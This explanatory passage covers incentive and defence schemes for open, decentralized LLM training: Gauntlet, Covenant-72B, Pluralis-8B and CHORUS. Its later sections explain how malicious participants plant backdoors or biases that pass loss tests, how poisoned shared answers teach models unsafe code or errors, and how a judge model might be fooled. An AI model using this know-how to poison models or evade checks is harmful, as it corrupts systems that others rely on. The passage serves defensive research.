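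Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, built a system called Gauntlet on this basis. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own tokens, and anyone can register. At the end of each round, every client uploads its update to cloud storage within a short window. Several validators, programs that do the server's job, read the updates and score the clients. Each validator puts up tokens as a deposit, and the one with the largest deposit publishes the list of accepted clients.

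In each round the validator picks five clients at random and computes

score(u) = L(w) − L(w + βu)

on a random sample of the training text. The factor β makes the test step smaller than the step the model will actually take, because one client's update is noisier than an average of many.

These scores are hard to compare across rounds. In the one-parameter example with β = 1, the client that sends +1.5 at w = 0 scores 3.38. In the next round, at w = 1.5, the same client sends +0.75 and scores 0.84, although its work is just as good, but it ranks second among the three clients both times. Gauntlet therefore keeps only each round's ranking and feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. OpenSkill raises a player's rating after a good result and lowers it after a bad one, by an amount that depends on the opponents' strength. It can rate players who have never played each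 other, which helps when the validator tests only a few clients at a time.

A client could earn a good rating without doing any work by copying an update that someone else has already uploaded. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each client its own portion of text in every round. The validator computes the client's score on the assigned text and again on random text, and updates a running average μ:

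μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · (+1 if the assigned score is higher, −1 if it is lower)

where γ sets how slowly old results fade. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on. If a client's assigned score is higher in 80% of the tests, μ settles around 0.6. A copied update comes from training on someone else's portion, so it should help the copier's portion no more than random text, and μ stays near zero. The client's overall score is μ times its OpenSkill rating, so a copier with an excellent rating still ends up with almost nothing. The check is weaker against a party that trains one update on the portions of several accounts and sends it under all their names, since every portion did go into it.

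The validator also checks many more clients in ways that need little compute. It multiplies μ by 0.75 each time a client misses the upload window, sends data in the wrong format or falls out of sync with the shared model. Four failures in a row cut μ to about a third. To check whether a client is in sync, the validator compares a few of the client's parameters with its own copy. Every round moves each parameter up or down by exactly one learning rate, so the size of the difference shows roughly how many rounds the client has missed.

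Each client receives tokens in proportion to the square of its score, measured from the lowest score in the group. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten GPUs would run one strong client instead of ten weak ones. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, one client with a score of 10 would earn 100 units, while ten clients with scores of 1 would earn 10 between them. But if ten times the computing power only multiplied the score by √10, both arrangements would earn 10 units, and if scores grew more slowly still, splitting would earn more. The rating comes from rankings, so it is not guaranteed to grow in proportion to the work.

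Only the 15 clients with the highest scores affect the model, and they all have equal weight. A new client starts with μ = 0 and has no influence, so a client gains nothing by whitewashing. Newcomers can still earn a place in the top 15 because the validator also tests clients outside it.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. They estimate that the clients processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but they could not measure the exact amount because clients were free to use more text than the standard program did. In the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with 15 machines, which suggests that the payments led some clients to do extra work.

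The finished model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the same as the conventionally trained model. It was half a point behind on a test of physical common sense and 0.3 points ahead on a test of school science. In separate simulations, OpenSkill reliably gave a higher rating to a client that trained on twice as much text and a lower one to a client that was three rounds behind.

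Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A client may do harm that the scores do not detect, and a client with a good score may send one very bad update, such as an enormous one that ruins the average in a single round, before the validator can lower that score. They reduce the second risk by scaling every update to the same length before averaging. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty clients and, in a simulation where all clients cooperated, did not slow training.

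Random testing makes the delay longer. If 25 clients are active and the validator tests five per round, a client in the top 15 has an 80% chance of not being tested in a given round. Giving the updates equal lengths limits the client's influence but doesn't fix it at one fifteenth, because Gauntlet keeps only the sign of each parameter's change after averaging. Where the honest updates to a parameter almost cancel out, a small contribution from one client can reverse the whole step for that parameter.

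### Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B

Two much larger open runs followed in 2026. In March, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) reported training a 72-billion-parameter model with Gauntlet in *Covenant-72B*. In July, *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) described Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis Research trained with a system that screens participants instead of testing their updates.

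| | First Gauntlet run | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Text processed, in tokens | 100 to 200 billion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Outside participants | 15 averaged per round | at least 70 in total, up to 20 averaged per round | 330 machines in total, about 60 at a time |
| Hardware expected of a client | none set | eight B200 data-centre GPUs | one GPU with 24 GB of memory |
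| Main check | loss test and assigned text | loss test and assigned text | software, identity and hardware before joining |
| Limit on one client's update | equal lengths | scaled to the median length | none in the averaging step |

Covenant-72B uses the median length as its reference. If one of 20 clients sends an update a hundred times longer than the others, the system scales it down to the median length, so it counts for about a twentieth of the result. This step relies on an honest majority, since malicious clients that took most of the 20 places could set the median length. But they would first have to pass the loss test, and each identity would have to do the work of an expensive machine.

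An average of 24.4 clients sent updates in each round, and the validator accepted an average of 16.9. Some of the rejected updates were late, faulty or poor, so the difference does not measure the number of attackers. Lidin and colleagues call the total of 70 identities a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change hands during the run. But one party can also hold several identities, so the true number could be lower.

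The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023 of about the same size, scored 65.6% after training on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6% compared with 84.3% for the Meta model. Lidin and colleagues released the model and its intermediate versions under an open licence. They also released a chat version, but did its final training themselves, outside the open run.

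Agora divides the model into seven consecutive stages, and each client holds a copy of only one. Small coordinating programs pass every piece of text through one client per stage and back. Each client trains its own copy, and every 20 steps the clients of a stage average 5% of their parameters to keep the copies from drifting apart. A loss test would be awkward here because nobody can measure the loss of one stage without running the other six.

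Pluralis therefore does most of its checking before a machine joins. A central service called the Authorizer measures the machine's memory and network connection, checks that other clients can reach it, and verifies that it runs an unmodified copy of the software. Each accepted client gets a short-lived signed credential. Clients show these credentials to one another before exchanging data, and Pluralis can exclude a client by refusing to renew its credential. A monitoring program then looks for unauthorised machines and forged progress reports, and the software shuts down a client that fails two of three consecutive averaging rounds.

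In marketplace terms, Gauntlet inspects deliveries and Agora licenses the sellers, so Agora's protection depends on how good its licensing is. Pluralis kept the first and last stages on its own machines and let only its own machines compute averages. Contributors therefore could not falsify an average themselves, but they could send false parameters to be averaged. In a typical middle stage, Pluralis held four of the 16 copies and contributors held 12. The average was a plain weighted mean, so one false copy could shift it by any amount. Each client also reported the example count that set its own weight, as in ordinary federated averaging. The averaging rule would do little to stop a participant who found a way to alter the numbers after the software check.

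The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Pluralis received more than three million requests to join from 612 network addresses and admitted 208 of those addresses at least once. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Training continued throughout, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster, and the loss ended at 2.41. Over the first 27,000 steps, the loss stayed slightly higher than in a reference run that used the same compression on reliable hardware. The loss rose briefly when many contributors left at once around step 40,000, and recovered within a few thousand steps.

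### What a loss test misses

These runs show that strangers can train a useful language model over ordinary internet connections while participants come and go. The tests of their defences mostly involved faults and idleness. The Gauntlet simulations used clients with extra data or an outdated model, the Covenant-72B evaluation measured quality, speed and participation, and the failure tests in *Agora* shut down machines in the middle of an averaging round. A determined attacker would instead do honest work to earn a place and add something harmful to its updates. Token payments discourage cheating by people who came for the tokens, but an attacker with another motive can accept the lost income.

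A small constant bias can easily pass a loss test. Suppose the validator's loss is again half the squared distance between w and 3, and a malicious client adds 0.1 to an honest update of +1.5 at w = 0. Its score rises from 3.38 to 3.52 because w is still far below 3. At w = 3, the best value, the two honest clients with unusual data send −0.5 and +0.5 and score −0.125 each. A malicious client that sends +0.1 scores −0.005, so it ranks above two of the three honest clients, although it is the only client that deliberately pushes the same way in every round.

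Backdoors are even harder to detect, because the validator is unlikely to draw an input that contains the trigger. Suppose an update lowers the average loss by 0.01 through honest training, but a hidden part raises the loss by 5 on one input in a million. The hidden part raises the average loss by only 0.000005, which is 1/2000 of the honest improvement. The client also trained on its assigned text, so it passes Gauntlet's other check. Good results on standard benchmarks don't rule out a backdoor either.

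### CHORUS

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how a backdoor spreads and proposed CHORUS, a defence that examines what a model does. In their setting, sixteen clients fine-tune a shared language model on private data without a server, and each exchanges adapters with three neighbours. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, about 80 megabytes here, that changes the behaviour of a large model whose own parameters stay fixed.

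One malicious client trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a particular word. The honest clients never saw such an example, but they averaged the malicious adapter into their own and passed the result on. After 24 rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused 48% to 63% of requests containing the word, depending on the model and dataset. The backdoor had hardly any visible effect for about ten rounds and then spread quickly, so a defence that waited to see an effect would act too late.

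In CHORUS, each client tests the adapters it receives by prompting them. The prompt contains a few example requests and answers, one of which pairs a randomly chosen word with a refusal. It then makes a new request containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though the chosen word is not the attacker's trigger. The client flags an adapter that refuses more than 25% of 30 prompts. The clients that received the same adapter then share their results and reject it if most of them flagged it.

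This test becomes less reliable as the attacker keeps training. The malicious adapter refused 93% of prompts in round 3 but only 47% by round 24, probably because a model that has thoroughly learned its trigger is less influenced by examples in the prompt. CHORUS therefore also looks for a memorised refusal. Clients collect sentences that an adapter keeps producing and measure how much more likely each sentence becomes when the prompt contains it as an example. The likelihood rises sharply unless the model has already memorised the sentence, in which case it barely changes.

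In one case, putting the attacker's refusal in the prompt made each of its tokens about 2.9 times as likely under the honest clients' own adapters, and slightly less likely under the malicious one. A client rejects an adapter if its response to any collected sentence is less than a tenth of that of the client's own adapter. In the tests, this ratio was at most 0.024 for attackers' adapters and at least 0.110 for honest ones. Like iCLUB, the method uses the receiver's own experience as the reference, although the vote on refusals still depends on other clients.

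Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, a filter that removes updates whose direction or signs differ from those of the rest. The table gives the share of trigger-word requests that the attacker's neighbours refused, and the share of honest adapters that each defence rejected.

| Model and dataset | Refused, no defence | Refused, AlignIns | Refused, CHORUS | Honest rejected, AlignIns | Honest rejected, CHORUS |
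|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

AlignIns stopped the backdoor in three of the four settings, but only by discarding about a third of the honest adapters. When there are only three neighbours to compare, some adapter nearly always looks like an outlier. CHORUS's two tests together caught every malicious adapter in every round. In the setting where Biswas and colleagues tried the tests separately, they caught 90% and 92%. An attacker that knew the honest clients' chosen words and trained against the refusal test eventually fooled that test, but the search for memorised sentences still caught the attacker.

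CHORUS makes each round take three to four times as long, mostly because clients must generate a lot of text to find the memorised sentences. It also requires most of every client's neighbours to be honest, so a client with three neighbours can have at most one attacker among them. The tests covered one to three attackers among 16 clients, and only backdoors that cause refusals. Both of CHORUS's checks test for refusals, so a backdoor that made the model give false advice would need different checks.

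### Attacks on shared post-training

After pre-training, developers often improve a model by having it answer questions and rewarding the correct answers. Groups can share this work by exchanging answers, which are much smaller than updates. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) found that malicious participants can corrupt the honest ones' models through the answers alone. When a quarter of the participants were malicious, honest models learned within 40 rounds to insert an irrelevant phrase into almost all of their answers. In other tests, honest models made the attackers' chosen arithmetic error about 90% of the time, included unsafe code in more than half of their programs, or more than doubled the length of their answers. Rewarding only correct answers did not prevent any of these attacks.

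Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. If all participants run the same model, each can check whether every token of an answer is among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. This check takes little computation and stopped the irrelevant phrase and the unsafe code, but not the arithmetic error. In the other defence, a separate language model judges each answer and cancels the reward if it finds something suspicious. It stopped the same two attacks, and the arithmetic error lasted about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. Neither defence stopped the long answers, because a long correct answer looks like honest work, so Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit for each task.

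The judge also rejected a quarter of the good honest answers. A larger judge accepted 96% of the good honest answers, but it also accepted 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, compared with 4% for the smaller one. None of the attackers adapted to the defences, and Blagoev and colleagues warn that an attacker could write answers to manipulate the judge.
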